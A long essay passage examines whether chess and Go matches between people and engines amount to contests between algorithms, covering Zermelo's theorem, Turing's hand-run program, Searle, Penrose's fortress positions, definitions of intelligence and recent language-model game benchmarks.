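Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo by carrying out, without a computer, a method that a program had found. Engines, for their part, now win games that people once thought required a mind. One argument concludes that a match between a person and an engine is only a match between two algorithms. (An algorithm is a procedure whose steps are so exact that following them takes no judgement.)

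1. A finite game with fixed rules has a best strategy, and some procedure can find it.
2. A person with paper and enough time can carry out any engine's procedure.
3. A human player's choices also come from some process.
4. Therefore a match compares two procedures and the resources that each is given.

The first two premises are mostly sound. The third is the weakest, because a process in a brain may not be a procedure that someone could write down and follow.

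### Does every game have a best strategy?

People usually credit the first premise to Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician who published a paper on chess in 1913. According to the theorem named after him, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Schwalbe and Walker translated the paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) and found that the theorem was only a small part of it. Zermelo wanted to define a winning position without mentioning a "perfect player" or anything else psychological. Roughly, a position is winning for White if there is a set of continuations that all end in a White win and include a reply to every move Black could make.

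Zermelo also asked how long a forced win can take, and claimed that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. He argued that if a position came up twice on the way to a win for White, White could have played the later moves the first time and won sooner. In 1927 Dénes König pointed out a gap in this proof, since Black might also play differently the first time, and László Kalmár closed it about a year later.

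Zermelo showed that the best move in chess is well defined, but he stated that he was not offering a method of practical play. Minimax is a procedure that would find that move, given an absurd amount of time. Zermelo did not use it, although many textbooks say that he worked backward from the end of the game. He wrote that if anyone worked out the result from the starting position, chess would "lose the character of a game at all".

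*On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017) extends the result to every two-player game with complete information, alternating moves and a limited number of stages. The extension does not cover StarCraft II, where players act at the same time and cannot see everything. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who predicts it, so the best strategy is to choose at random, which a procedure can also do by using a die.

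No chess or Go engine plays perfectly, so the premise of perfect play does not describe real engines. It matters to the argument because it implies that nothing in such a game requires more than a procedure.

### Turing's paper machine

Alan Turing tested the second premise on himself by carrying out a chess program by hand. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) describes the program, which Turing wrote with David Champernowne. It counted a pawn as 1 point, a knight as 3, a bishop as 3½, a rook as 5 and a queen as 10, and followed captures until no more were possible. It also added 0.2 points for each square a pawn had advanced. To measure how exposed the king was, the player imagined a queen on the king's square, counted its possible moves, and subtracted the square root of that number from the score.

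These rules are exact enough to settle the first move. Moving the king's pawn two squares to e4 gives the imaginary queen two moves, while moving it one square to e3 gives it only one. Everything else is equal, so the comparison is

pawn to e4: 0.4 − √2 ≈ −1.0

pawn to e3: 0.2 − √1 = −0.8.

The program should therefore have opened by moving the king's pawn to e3, but in his 1952 game against his colleague Alick Glennie, Turing moved it to e4.

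In 2004, programmers at the software company ChessBase rebuilt Alan Turing's chess program, and it departed in ten places from the recorded game, for which Turing had worked out the program's moves by hand. They looked for their mistake for weeks. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, then wrote his own version, which made most of the same departures. Finally, Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing during the war, told them to look for the error in Turing's calculations. Mathias Feist, who programmed the reconstruction, thinks Turing saw that the shorter pawn move earned 0.2 points less, assumed that the rest of the score was equal and didn't finish the calculation.

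Glennie won after 29 moves, when White's queen took a pawn and Black pinned the queen against the king. The reconstructed program would have moved a rook instead, so the blunder that ended the game was probably Turing's rather than the program's. The best-known example of a person executing a chess program therefore probably includes an error in execution. A more careful clerk could have done the sums correctly, so it is still true that a person with enough time could execute the program, but "enough time" has to include time for checking.

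Accounts of how long Turing took range from 15 minutes a move to more than half an hour. The reconstruction takes less than five milliseconds a move, so it is at least 180,000 times faster. It is still a weak player. Kasparov beat it in 16 moves at a conference in 2012, according to the University of Manchester's *Kasparov versus Turing*.

Deep Blue's procedure would take a person much longer. At one position a minute, without rest, one second of its search at the advertised speed would take

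200,000,000 minutes ÷ 525,960 minutes in a year ≈ 380 years.

At one position a minute, a person would need about 43,000 years to work through a three-minute Deep Blue search by hand, based on the machine's average speed in the 1997 match. Even that pace is optimistic, since the evaluation function had about 8,000 features. A person could in principle also do a self-play engine's calculations by hand, because running a neural network is only arithmetic. The small Leela network that Monroe and colleagues tested uses 7.6 billion operations to choose a move, which would take a person 241 years at one operation a second.

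Two hundred million well-organised people, each scoring one position a minute, could finish Deep Blue's three-minute search in under two hours. They would choose the same move as the machine but lose the game on time. The argument's conclusion therefore depends largely on its last phrase, about the resources each procedure is given.

### What a match cannot decide

The conclusion can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that an algorithm can play the game, possibly better than any person, as engines already do in chess and Go. The strong reading is that human thought is itself an algorithm. For that, the third premise would have to be that the process in a player's head is one a clerk could carry out on paper. As stated, the premise is only that some process is at work, which hardly anyone denies.

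We cannot tell from match results whether human thinking is an algorithm. Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue because his thinking was a better algorithm, or lost to a machine that calculated more even though his thinking was not an algorithm at all.

More games would not settle whether Kasparov chose his moves by an algorithm. The number of possible chess games is finite, so a finite list could contain the move he would make at every point in every game. A program could then play exactly like him by reading moves off the list. His moves therefore could not prove that he was doing something no algorithm can imitate, however inspired they were. The list would not show that he used an algorithm either, because such a list could be made for any kind of player.

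### Intuition and understanding

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued that experts, unlike beginners, do not follow rules. In his view, a chess master looks at a position and sees what to play. Van Gelder's essay on the Kasparov match, *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997), reports Dreyfus's broader claim that common sense depends on everyday know-how that people can never fully spell out for a computer.

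In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) answered a similar objection after Deep Blue's win. When people told him that grandmasters do not examine 200 million move sequences a second, he asked how they knew. They usually said that grandmasters are not aware of doing so. McDermott replied that people are not aware of how they recognise a spoken word either. He doubted that grandmasters search as Deep Blue did, but he imagined them comparing the position with 10,000 they had studied. The grandmaster would notice only that the right one came to mind. If a computer did the same thing, we could watch it work through all 10,000, and we would call it blind.

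McDermott's reply shows that a feeling of insight is poor evidence that no algorithm is at work, but it doesn't show that one is. The Go engines are a better answer to Dreyfus, though they also support part of his view. Nobody managed to write down what strong Go players know, much as he would have predicted. AlphaGo's policy network still learned a good deal of it from their games, and a clerk could do the network's arithmetic without being able to state a single rule of good play. Dreyfus's objection therefore holds against algorithms built from rules that experts write down, but many algorithms contain no such rules.

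John Searle accepted that a program might perform as well as a person but denied that this was enough for understanding. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols and produces replies that convince native speakers, without understanding any of the Chinese. In a chess version, someone who has never heard of chess could follow Turing's instructions and make legal and fairly sensible moves without knowing that they were part of a game.

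Searle's critics often reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. No match could settle this dispute, because both sides would expect the same moves. Aaronson (2011) notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that if Searle's best friend turned out to have a microchip instead of a brain, Searle would conclude that the friend had never been a person.

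### Penrose's chess positions

The mathematician Roger Penrose looked for a difference between what people and machines can do. His main argument starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Penrose believes that human mathematicians can see that such a system is consistent, so they must be doing something that no computer does. The usual replies, which Aaronson summarises, are that mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before, and that a computer also allowed to make mistakes is not bound by the theorem in the way the argument needs.

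In 2017 the Penrose Institute published a chess position meant to defeat a computer but not an average player. Capital letters represent White's pieces, and White's pawns move up the board.

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
4  r p P . . b . .
3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black is ahead by a queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn, but only the bishops can move, and all three move only on dark squares. White's pawns are all on light squares, so if the king stays on light squares too, Black can never attack anything. White only has to avoid capturing a rook, because that capture would let Black's other pieces out. White can then claim a draw under the 50-move rule.

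ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) discusses a position in which the engine Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead and Houdini 5 put Black 24.91 ahead. Its author, Frederic Friedel, still expected engines to draw as White, because nothing would cause them to make a mistake, and some readers tested this. In an explanation quoted by Futility Closet (2020), Penrose accepted that the programs had played correctly and drawn, but maintained that they did not understand the position. In a contest, therefore, engine and human got the same half point from this position.

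Friedel thought one of his own puzzles, from 1992, was a better test. In it, White is far behind in material and can draw only by giving up more. Friedel reported that engines chose the wrong plan and lost.

*Diversifying AI*, the 2023 DeepMind paper, tested a version of AlphaZero on 53 positions, including some of Penrose's and other fortresses, in which the weaker side's defence cannot be broken. The researchers then had AlphaZero practise by playing itself from such positions, without showing it the solutions.

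| Positions AlphaZero practised from | Positions in the test | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 53 | 4% |
| All 53 | The same 53 | 96% |
| All 53, with changes that made it explore more | The same 53 | 100% |
| A random part of the set | The rest of the set | 88% |
| One Penrose position | Another Penrose position | 12% |

*Diversifying AI* concludes that there is "no fundamental or incomputable problem" in these puzzles. The 88% supports that, since AlphaZero had not practised from those positions and so could not have memorised them. The 12% shows that what it learned did not carry over far, whereas a person who has seen why the bishops are harmless would probably recognise the same idea elsewhere. This difference is real, but it concerns how much each learns from an example.

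Programmers can also address the weakness directly, as in Crystal, a version of Stockfish that includes code for detecting fortresses. Nobody seems to have published a newer test on Penrose's positions, so it is unclear how the engines of 2026 would score.

Aaronson gives a similar example from outside chess. If the task is to put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes without any sharing, the standard logic programs of the time would try one arrangement after another, practically forever, while a person sees at once why it cannot work. Aaronson adds that anyone who wants to base a test on this difference has to explain why no efficient program could ever detect such patterns.

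### A machine that only looks things up

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a table that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine looks up the conversation so far and gives the stored reply. It seems intelligent from outside but does no reasoning, so Block concluded that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence.

An endgame tablebase is a small machine of this kind. Nobody supposes that it thinks about its move, because all the calculation took place when someone built the table.

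Aaronson estimates how large a lookup table Block's machine would need. He assumes, generously, that two people would exchange at most 10^20 bits before one was satisfied that the other was conscious. A table of every such exchange is finite, so a computer could in principle pass the test by looking up its replies. But the table would have up to about 2^(10^20) entries, far too many for the observable universe. He concludes that anyone who says a computer could never hold such a conversation has to say how much time and memory the computer is allowed.

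Some of Searle's critics agree that a giant lookup table would understand nothing, but argue that a program small enough to exist could not work that way. To produce the same replies from so little memory, it would need something like concepts and reasoning. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting, but he is reluctant to say that efficiency separates having a mind from not having one. By contrast, *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a lookup table as a way of replacing calculation with memory, and dismisses such tables as irrelevant to the philosophy of mind.

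*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* reports that the computation needed to train a network to play Hex perfectly grew only about sevenfold when the board went from 8×8 to 9×9. Each cell is empty or holds one of two colours, so the 17 extra cells multiply the possible arrangements by 3^17, or about 129 million, and a table with an entry for each would grow at roughly that rate. The network must have been using regularities in the game that a table does not use.

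Complexity theory, which Aaronson draws on, studies how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, so it is of little use for analyzing a single 8×8 chessboard. The general point still applies to the reduction argument, because a lookup table and a neural network could make identical moves in every game, and calling both algorithms would hide nearly everything that distinguishes them.

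### Who was Kasparov playing?

It seems odd to call a machine Kasparov's opponent if it only executes a procedure. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, thought the opponent was the team that built it. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), the interviewer recalls the phrase "man as performer versus man as toolmaker" from Hsu's book, and Hsu agrees with it. He says the team knew it was not building an intelligent machine, only "something that does one computation really well". EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* reports that he considered Kasparov's the only intelligence at the board.

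The way Deep Blue acquired its chess knowledge supports him. Joel Benjamin played the machine daily and took back his own moves until he found one that exposed a mistake. He also gave the engineers the idea behind the rook-scoring rule that mattered in game 2.

Neither Hsu nor Benjamin could have beaten Kasparov at chess. They succeeded by building a machine that played better than they did, so they were competing at engineering while Kasparov was competing at chess.

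Hsu's view is harder to apply to an engine trained by self-play. AlphaGo Zero's makers designed its network and its training, but they did not specify what a good position looks like. Similarly, nobody intended KataGo to misjudge large rings of stones. The makers still deserve credit for the engine, much as a teacher deserves credit for a champion, but we don't say that the teacher won the title.

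The contestant is whoever or whatever selects the moves during the match. By this standard, Pelrine's wins over KataGo were his own. A clerk who worked through Stockfish's calculations on paper would not count as a strong player, because Stockfish's procedure, not the clerk, would be selecting the moves. Deep Blue is a mixed case, because its makers could change the program between games and had chosen some of its moves in advance, including the knight sacrifice that decided game 6. Hsu's description fits Deep Blue's match better than AlphaGo Zero's games.

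### Does the argument extend to mathematics?

Proving a given mathematical statement has something in common with playing a game, although mathematics seems more open-ended than chess. In a formal proof, each line must follow from earlier lines by fixed rules, and a computer can check every step. A program could therefore list all strings of symbols, shortest first, and test whether each is a proof of the statement. If a proof exists, the program will find it.

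Unlike a game of chess, the search for a proof may never end. Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can always tell which ones. Limiting the proof's length makes the search finite but still infeasible, since there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, strings of 1,000 binary symbols.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked whether a machine could find proofs much faster than by trying every possibility. In a passage Aaronson quotes, Gödel wrote that if the time needed grew only in proportion to the length of the proof, or to its square, machines could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. Computer scientists now study a version of Gödel's question as the P versus NP problem, which remains open.

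In November 2026 a mathematician and a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes the announcement by Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, that he had found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's model. By his account, he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

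Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed it. Their statement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) describes four checks:

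- The code proves the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts had examined before.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained identical proof files.
- Two separate tools confirmed that nobody had slipped in a changed definition or an extra axiom.
- Independently written checkers accepted the whole proof, in case Lean itself had a bug. One took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

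A person reading one line of the code every ten seconds, without rest, would need more than five years to finish. As with Deep Blue's search, a human could do the check in principle, but only a machine can do it in a practical amount of time.

The proof extends the weak conclusion beyond games. In 2011 Aaronson suggested that people might keep an advantage in searches with a deeper structure, such as the search for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is that kind of search, and a program supplied one of the important ideas. Listing strings of symbols would never have reached a proof of this size, so Alpöge and Claude must have searched very selectively, as a strong player does. Because they worked together, the result does not show what either could have done alone. It also neither supports nor weakens the strong conclusion, since an algorithm can contribute to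 a proof whether or not Alpöge's own thinking is algorithmic.

Proving a statement is only part of mathematics. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge's announcement was four pages long and came without a paper. Five days later, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that there was still no complete explanation for human readers. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but it does not test whether an explanation is clear or a question was worth asking.

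In most other work, the first premise fails because nobody can list the options or define a win. Van Gelder gives the example of being asked how you are doing, where the right answer depends on who is asking, in what tone and where. In 1997 he thought machines might need centuries to acquire the common sense for this. Language models such as Claude now answer such questions easily, and a clerk could in principle work through their arithmetic too, so the second premise still holds. But a contest in conversation or poetry has no rule that decides the winner. Two judges may prefer different poems, and they have no procedure for checking which of them is right.

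## Does winning at a game show greater intelligence?

Before machines could play chess well, many people expected that doing so would require intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program called NSS, argued that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. A year earlier, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

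The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Kasparov thought much the same in 1989. Hoekenga quotes him as saying that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people. He considered such a computer impossible.

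Deep Blue beat the champion and could do none of those things. In 1973, Simon and William Chase had proposed that chess masters rely on tens of thousands of patterns of pieces that they have learned to recognise. If so, mastery is largely knowledge of chess, which fits poorly with the idea that chess is the core of intellect. Hofstadter told The New York Times in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

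### A little bit intelligent

McDermott used the same comparison a year later to argue the opposite. He said that Deep Blue really thinks about chess, just as an aeroplane really flies. The two men agreed about what the machine did but disagreed about what counts as "thinking". Hofstadter used the word for a particular way of reaching good moves, while McDermott used it for any process that produces them.

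McDermott's main argument was that nobody can dismiss Deep Blue just because its individual steps are unintelligent. Any real explanation of intelligence has to build it from smaller pieces that are not intelligent. A single nerve cell, for example, does not understand chess. He also noted that chess masters could follow a log of Deep Blue's calculations, so its reasoning was not wholly unlike theirs.

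McDermott thought Deep Blue's real limitation was its narrowness, since it could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or discuss the game afterwards. He called it "a little bit" intelligent because it held a great deal of knowledge about one tiny area. By this reasoning the Nim machine at the World's Fair was a little bit intelligent too. McDermott could accept that, since the Nim machine used one rule and Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 8,000 features. On this view, Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, who had ability in many areas, showed only that it had a lot of ability in one.

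### Racing fruit flies

In *AI as Sport* (1997), John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took up Kronrod's comparison of chess with the fruit fly. He complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race. That would have produced some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

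He named three habits of human players that he thought programs would need for harder problems:

- People consider only a few promising moves. Early programs did this too, but around 1969 programmers found that examining every move worked better, because the early programs sometimes discarded good ones.
- People who have rejected a move in one position tend to reject it in similar positions. An early Soviet program could do this, but later programs rejected the same moves millions of times each.
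- People divide the board into regions, analyse each one partly on its own and then consider how they interact.

McCarthy imagined a chessboard 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play almost as well on it as on a normal board, but the programs of 1997 could not search deeply on it. He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second a move on a single model of computer, so that programmers could win only by having better ideas.

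Later programs support part of McCarthy's argument. AlphaGo used its policy network to search selectively, an approach that chess programmers had dropped, and modern chess programs can play at a champion's level with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computation, as he expected. But he thought that dividing the board was "absolutely necessary for Go", and AlphaGo had no separate step for this. DeepMind built AlphaGo to win matches, so the desire to win did not always keep researchers from finding new methods.

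### Do critics keep moving the goalposts?

Some people think critics refuse to give machines credit. Davies (2006), in *Happy Deep Blue Day*, complained that as soon as a program can do something, people stop seeing that ability as a sign of intelligence. He repeated a joke among researchers that AI stands for "Almost Implemented".

People had treated chess as a test of intelligence because they believed that playing it well required general abilities. Deep Blue's win showed that it did not, which was a good reason to drop the test. It would be unreasonable to drop a test just because a machine had passed it. Similarly, a doctor should stop relying on a blood test after learning that it often comes back positive in healthy patients.

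The timing also counts against the charge. In Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*, the historian Thomas Haigh says it was clear by the 1970s that the techniques making chess programs stronger had nothing to do with general intelligence. If he is right, many researchers gave up on chess as a test some twenty years before a machine beat the champion. Hofstadter and Kasparov evidently had not, so the charge is fairer against them than against those researchers.

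A critic who rejects every test after a machine passes it makes the claim that machines lack intelligence impossible to disprove. Critics can avoid this by defining intelligence before they see the results.

### Two definitions

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to a player's actions and gives a reward, so a game against a particular opponent is one example. Schaul and colleagues give the formula, which in slightly different notation is

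Υ(*π*) = sum over all environments *μ* of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*).

Here *π* is the player, *V* is the total reward the player can expect in environment *μ*, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a game that takes 20 bits more to describe than another counts about a millionth as much. Describing the rules of chess takes far more than 20 extra bits compared with noughts and crosses, so on this measure a player loses much more by being unable to play noughts and crosses than it gains by playing chess perfectly.

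Nobody can calculate a player's score, because no procedure can always find the shortest program. The formula also ignores how much computation a player uses, so two players that always act identically get the same score even if one needs vastly more.

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition in 2019 that puts effort at the centre. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For each task, leaving out some weights, a system earns roughly

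skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and its intelligence is the average over a range of tasks. Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts learning. Experience is what it encounters while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when the situations in the final test differ greatly from those the system has met. Chollet's reason for dividing by priors and experience was that developers can buy almost any level of skill at one task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data.

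The table ranks three players by strength at chess and by each definition of intelligence. The rankings in the last two columns are judgements, because nobody has measured those qualities. "AlphaZero" here means the program together with its training procedure.

| Player | Strength at chess | Legg and Hutter | Chollet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| Deep Blue | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd |
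| A typical grandmaster | 3rd | 1st | 1st |

On Legg and Hutter's measure, a human grandmaster ranks first because a person can cope with countless environments, including simple ones. AlphaZero can learn several board games if someone supplies the rules, while Deep Blue can earn a reward only in chess. Deep Blue also does badly on Chollet's measure because its engineers and grandmasters supplied most of its chess knowledge. AlphaZero began with little more than the rules but needed tens of millions of practice games, whereas a person who plays ten games a day for ten years plays about 36,500.

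Chollet's ranking depends on how one counts experience. According to DeepMind, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training, far less time than anyone has taken to become a grandmaster. AlphaZero learned chess far more efficiently than any person in terms of hours, but far less efficiently in terms of games. A grandmaster also starts with abilities such as eyesight, language and a grasp of what it means to threaten something, and learns from books that other people wrote.

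The two definitions would differ more sharply on a system containing separate engines for a thousand games. Its score under Legg and Hutter's formula would rise with every game it could play, but it would score low under Chollet's because its makers would have built each skill separately and the system could not learn a new game.

### Many games, or better moves?

Schaul and colleagues proposed making Legg and Hutter's measure usable by restricting the environments to games and writing the rules of each in a special language. A computer would draw games at random, with shorter descriptions more likely to come up, and the player's score would be its average result over the games drawn. The estimate would become more accurate with every game, so the testers could stop at any time.

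The player would get a fixed amount of time for each game, which it could divide between practice and scored play. Schaul and colleagues included practice because learning quickly seems to be part of intelligence. They did not want to score improvement itself, since a player could then get a high score by losing its first games on purpose. Deep Blue would score close to zero on this test, and a person would probably do reasonably well. The result would still depend on the language used to describe the games, because a game with a short description in one language may have a long one in another.

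Another proposal keeps to a single game and examines every move. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) defines a "Game Intelligence" score that rises with a player's results and falls with the size of the player's mistakes, as judged by a strong engine. For ordinary players, the score also accounts for opponents' Elo ratings. It follows the IQ scale, with a human average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Ismail calculated scores from more than 1.5 billion chess moves.

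In world championship games, Magnus Carlsen scored highest, at 161, and Viswanathan Anand was second at 159, although Anand lost slightly less through his moves, as measured by the engine. Ismail infers that Carlsen's style leads his opponents to make more mistakes. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official champion, scored 143. All versions of Stockfish together averaged 172 in games against other engines.

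These numbers are useful for describing how someone plays chess because they reflect the dozens of decisions a player makes in each game, while a single result can depend on luck. But 161 is not Carlsen's IQ, and the 11-point gap between him and Stockfish does not mean that they are nearly equal, because their scores come from games against very different opponents. Stockfish would beat him almost every time. Measuring chess ability more precisely also does not show whether it is related to any other ability.

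### Does chess skill go with other abilities?

In people it does, though only weakly. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined the available studies in a 2016 meta-analysis. They reported these correlations with chess skill, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Ability | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0.24 |
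| Acquired knowledge | 0.22 |
| Short-term memory | 0.25 |
| Processing speed | 0.24 |
| Numerical ability | 0.35 |
| Verbal ability | 0.19 |
| Visuospatial ability | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.24 is small. Take someone whose chess is two standard deviations above average, better than about 98% of the group. On a reasoning test with a standard deviation of 15, the best guess is that this person scores

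2 × 0.24 × 15 ≈ 7 points

above average. The link was also weaker among better players. The correlation with fluid reasoning was 0.32 for players without a rating or rank and 0.14 for those with one, and it was 0.32 for young people and 0.11 for adults. One plausible explanation is that quick thinking helps beginners, while practice matters more later. Another is that strong players differ less from each other in reasoning, which lowers a correlation.

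Learning chess does not seem to make people better at other things. In a trial in 100 English primary schools, half the schools gave a year group about 30 hours of chess lessons. A year later, those pupils did no better at mathematics than pupils at the other schools.

Even between two people, a win at chess is poor evidence of who is more intelligent. The correlation between chess skill and intelligence can't be used to compare a person with an engine, because it was found in people, who learn chess with the same brain they use for everything else.

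Engines transfer almost none of their skill to other problems. Murray Campbell told Live Science that IBM's scientists spent years on Deep Blue and all it could do was play chess. A trained AlphaZero network is nearly as limited. It takes in a board of 64 squares, so someone would have to rebuild and retrain it before it could accept a position from McCarthy's wide chessboard. Within chess, a version of AlphaZero that had practised from one of Penrose's positions solved another only 12% of the time.

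The methods used to build a game engine can transfer to other problems even when the engine itself cannot. In 2011, Schaul and colleagues answered "well, no" to the earlier argument that serious progress at chess would produce techniques for real-world problems. Self-play methods have since transferred better. DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given their rules for use in its search. AlphaTensor, another successor, treated multiplying grids of numbers as a one-player game and found faster ways to do it. But each new use needed new training, and people chose the problem and turned it into something like a game, so the transfer depended largely on the researchers' own thinking.

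### Language models at chess and poker

Unlike Deep Blue, general-purpose language models can converse, write programs and help prove theorems, but nobody designed them to play chess. Companies have begun to test them on games partly because models were scoring close to full marks on many older tests.

OpenAI's o3 won a 2025 chess tournament between large language models without losing a game, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final, according to the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*. The website Kaggle has since run much larger contests. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results in three games for models available in February 2026. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of two-player poker, with every deal played twice and the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. The third game was Werewolf, in which eight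 players talk and vote to find two secret werewolves among them.

The chess ratings start at 0 for the weakest model, so they are not comparable with human ratings. The poker figures are big blinds (a standard forced bet) won or lost per 100 hands.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings | Place in Werewolf (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 | 1st |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 | 2nd |
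| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | — |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 3rd |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 7th |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 8th |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 4th |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best chess player but lost money at poker, where it folded too many hands. GPT-5.2 was fourth at chess but won at poker by a wide margin. Claude Opus 4.5 was far behind Grok 4 at chess but ahead of it at Werewolf. Ranking these models' intelligence by a single game would give a different order for each game, even though all of them are general-purpose systems and played under the same rules.

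The models had to work out for themselves which moves were legal, and they lost if they failed four times in a row. The two Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 extra attempts a game. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always needed more than five a game and often more than ten. Most errors came in the second half of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this is partly because the models had memorised standard openings. A common mistake was leaving the king in check.

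Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes the models as relying on pattern recognition and "intuition", much as people do. This comparison is plausible for the Gemini models. It works less well for the weakest models, because a human player who could not keep track of the pieces by the middle of the game would be a beginner.

### How far behind the engines are they?

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) rate language models on a scale that allows comparison with people and engines. They had newer language models play 32 games each against eight engines whose strength they matched to Lichess ratings. They also built a model called Queen, which combines a small language model with one of Leela's networks. The rating for that Leela network, playing without search, comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess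 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

| Player | Rating on the Lichess scale |
|---|---|
| Leela network without search | 2987 |
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions a move | 2838 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions a move | 2597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions a move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

With only 32 games, each new rating could easily be off by more than 100 points, so Gemini's lead over Sol may be chance. The engines' lead is much too large to be chance. By the Elo formula, Sol should score about one point in 200 games against the Leela network. Sol played about as well as Stockfish limited to 100 positions a move, roughly twice as many as de Groot's master considered. Stockfish examines that many in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a game by Sol often cost more than $15.

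The engines are even further ahead at full strength. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a leading engine list rated Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026, but those figures are on a different scale. Nobody seems to have published a comparable chess rating for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or the latest Claude models, which may well be stronger.

Queen, a language model that reads the output of the Leela chess network, shows how little of such a system's skill has to come from the language model. At an early stage of training, Queen was rated 1782. A version that received the same information about the board as text, without the network, lost all 32 of its games. A version that had the network but skipped the training in reading its output also lost every game, so the network alone was not enough. The finished Queen was still 290 points weaker than the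 network inside it, so some of the network's skill was lost in the conversion to words.

Playing better did not make Queen better at explaining. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the models' explanations on their use of chess concepts, from 1 to 5. Sol received 3.61, Gemini 3.30, Luna 2.94 and Queen 2.76. Sol graded its own explanations too, which is a reason to doubt its score. That concern applies less to Gemini, which also scored well above Queen despite being about 500 rating points weaker.

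### Games that nobody has seen before

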